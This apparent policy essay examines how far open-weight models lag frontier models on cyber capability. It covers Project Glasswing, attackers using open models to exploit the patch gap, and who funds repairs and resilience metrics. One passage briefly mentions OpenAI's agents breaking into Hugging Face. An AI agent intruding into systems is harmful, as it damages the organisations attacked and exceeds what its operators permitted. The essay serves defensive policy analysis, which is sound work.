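*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and proprietary models on an index of general ability. An open model's lag is the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. The lag grows between releases, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. On Epoch AI's index, the best open models have been four months behind on average since January.

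Hacking skills matter more for attacks on infrastructure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The paper puts the open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, still rated the best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, as significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. When AI improves quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

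The lag seems to have stopped shrinking since then. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes that estimate for GLM-5.3, a later model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with a closed model from June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of *G* for cyberattacks. None of these tests cover biology, so they provide little evidence about the lag there. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case they could have warned others sooner.

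A developer can try to lengthen the buffer by leaving dangerous skills out of an open model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3.

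Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells to programmers. Attackers could also switch to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7%. The precaution was worthwhile, but it probably gave defenders very little extra time. It was also voluntary, and according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, even the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

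### What defenders can finish in half a year

The table compares some defences with a lag of six months. The last column shows how far ahead of the first capable model a government would have to start.

| Defence | Time needed | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing crashed computers by hand, as after the CrowdStrike failure | Days | None |
| Developing a vaccine, from the publication of the COVID-19 genome to the first approvals | 11 months | 5 months |
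| Making a large transformer | 12–24 months | 6–18 months |
| Opening a chip factory, from TSMC's announcement of its first Arizona plant to volume production | About 4½ years | About 4 years |

Eleven months was exceptionally fast for a vaccine against a new disease, and producing enough for the world took much longer. Existing medicines can be ready sooner, as long as factories have spare capacity and governments order before everyone else does.

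Control systems in utilities are harder to put in a table because the work depends on the site. Hendrycks and colleagues note that repairs can be delayed for years. Engineers may also have to shut down equipment to replace its software. Suppose an electricity company has 400 substations and can take ten a month out of service to install new control software. Updating them all would take 40 months. In six months the company could finish 60, so it should start with those whose failure would affect the most people and disconnect as many of the others as it can from the internet.

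Delaying the release of an open model by two months would help software companies repair flaws, but it would make almost no difference to anyone waiting for an electrical transformer. Defences that take a long time to build require either early forecasts or governments that start building without one. Starting without a forecast is easiest to justify for equipment that is also useful after storms and wars.

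New capabilities may also arrive faster than defenders can adapt to the old ones. If hacking skills improve greatly every six months, a two-year repair programme will end after four such improvements. An offline copy of a hospital's records loses less of its value, because the hospital can restore the records from it no matter which flaw the attackers used.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest test so far of using a buffer began in April 2026, when Anthropic started Project Glasswing. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it let defenders use the model first, beginning with about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, which had to meet security requirements.

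Finding software flaws has proved easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the limit is now the time people need to verify, report and repair them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The projects had confirmed repairs for 97 of those flaws, or about 6%.

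At that pace, the other 1,499 would take about two years. The true figure is probably lower, because many reports were only weeks old and some projects may have repaired flaws without confirming it. The count also excludes flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds it strange that so few repairs had followed, criticises Anthropic for withholding details, and rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers with other models could have found many of the same flaws, and the head start was smaller than it looked. AISI saw an unusually large jump in Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but it saw one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month.

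Open models had roughly caught up by November. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. If Mythos 5 is at least as skilled as Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted no more than seven months, from early April to 4 November. At the pace of the first weeks, open-source projects would have fixed less than a third of the 1,596 flaws by then.

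In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", that has already strained emergency response teams. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing software, but expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. His view of the strain is plausible, because a flaw that someone reports is safer than one that only attackers know about.

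But repairs can also help attackers. Some software projects publish a repair in their code before users receive it in an update. An attacker can then compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to do this for six releases of the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks before the updates reached users, for about $1,000 each. Defenders against this kind of attack have only the time between a repair's publication and its installation, rather than months.

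Project Glasswing shows how prevention can give defenders time to build resilience. Anthropic restricted access to a dangerous capability, and defenders used the delay to find flaws that they could then repair. But a hospital outside the programme benefits only once its software supplier issues an update and the hospital installs it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, but few hospitals have that kind of expertise. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

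### Who pays

Many repairs are slow because the people who could pay for them would receive little of the benefit. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same free software, and a flaw in it will cost each of them an average of €1,000. A €20,000 repair would save the companies €10 million in total, but none of them has a reason to spend €20,000 to save €1,000. The person doing the repair may be an unpaid volunteer.

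A government could pay for such repairs, or require companies that sell products containing the software to contribute. AI developers could also pay, since their models are increasing the workload. This would be fair to the volunteers, but a developer that released an open model without first looking for flaws would avoid paying unless the law covered it too.

The largest private pledge is the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion, which also has to cover medical research. It will have no effect until the money reaches the people doing the work. To illustrate, if half went to resilience and was spread evenly over ten years, it would provide $1.25 billion a year. That is far more than AISI's grants, but even the full $25 billion would cover only a quarter of the $100 billion that Denkenberger and colleagues estimated for protecting the world's grids.

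Governments can find such sums when they see a strategic reason. The United States is spending nearly $12 billion on TSMC's factories in Arizona, about 60% of the estimated cost of protecting the American grid. Climate policy shows that governments can also fund adaptation on a large scale while trying to prevent the harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, though this doesn't mean that 27% is the right share for AI.

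### Measuring progress

A treasury that paid for resilience would want to know whether it was working. In September 2025 Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed measuring a country in three parts:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as reliance on digital services or poor public health.
- **Coping capacity** covers the resources for an immediate response, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and how quickly organisations install security updates.
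- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term changes, such as training security staff, screening DNA orders and protecting critical infrastructure.

They tried the framework on Australia using public data and identified several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better cybersecurity in government. But they gave no overall score, partly because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can show whether Australia is doing better than its neighbours but not whether it could withstand an attack. Some of the indicators are also indirect. One suggestion is to estimate the number of cybersecurity professionals from the number of people using GitHub, a site where programmers of all kinds share code.

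Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators indicative and ask other researchers to validate it. They did not compare the indicators with how well countries came through real shocks. That comparison matters because a high score doesn't guarantee a good response. The Global Health Security Index, which they found useful for biological risks, ranked the United States and the United Kingdom as the two best-prepared countries in the world in 2019, but both then had high death rates from COVID-19. Older populations and more complete records of deaths explain part of this. The framework also leaves out loss of control, because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to measure a society's readiness for it.

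*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents. Its 16 indicators include how much agents may do without approval, whether someone can stop them quickly, and whether the company repairs the harm they cause. A company can also make society more vulnerable simply by selling agents to organisations that come to depend on them.

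Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to Microsoft. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Microsoft did best where resilience also helps it sell products, such as security software and tools that verify an agent's identity. They found less evidence of measures that might cost it money or embarrass it, such as compensation for people harmed, emergency shutdown obligations and public reports of incidents. The economics of shared benefits would predict this pattern, though one company is too small a sample to confirm it.

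The method assesses what Microsoft publishes, so Simons and colleagues can't verify that the company does what its documents describe, or that it lacks a measure the documents don't mention. They also want researchers to test whether different people would classify the same passages the same way. A company could improve its result by writing better documents without making its customers any safer.

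Measuring time would be more informative. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out, so it makes sense to measure how fast that happens. A regulator could record how long hospitals and utilities take to install urgent security updates and compare that with how long open models lag behind the leading ones. If the typical hospital took 200 days and the lag was 150, attackers would have 50 days to exploit a flaw with an open model before the hospital fixed it. The regulator could then see whether a year of spending had shortened that period, and check the figures against the next real attack.
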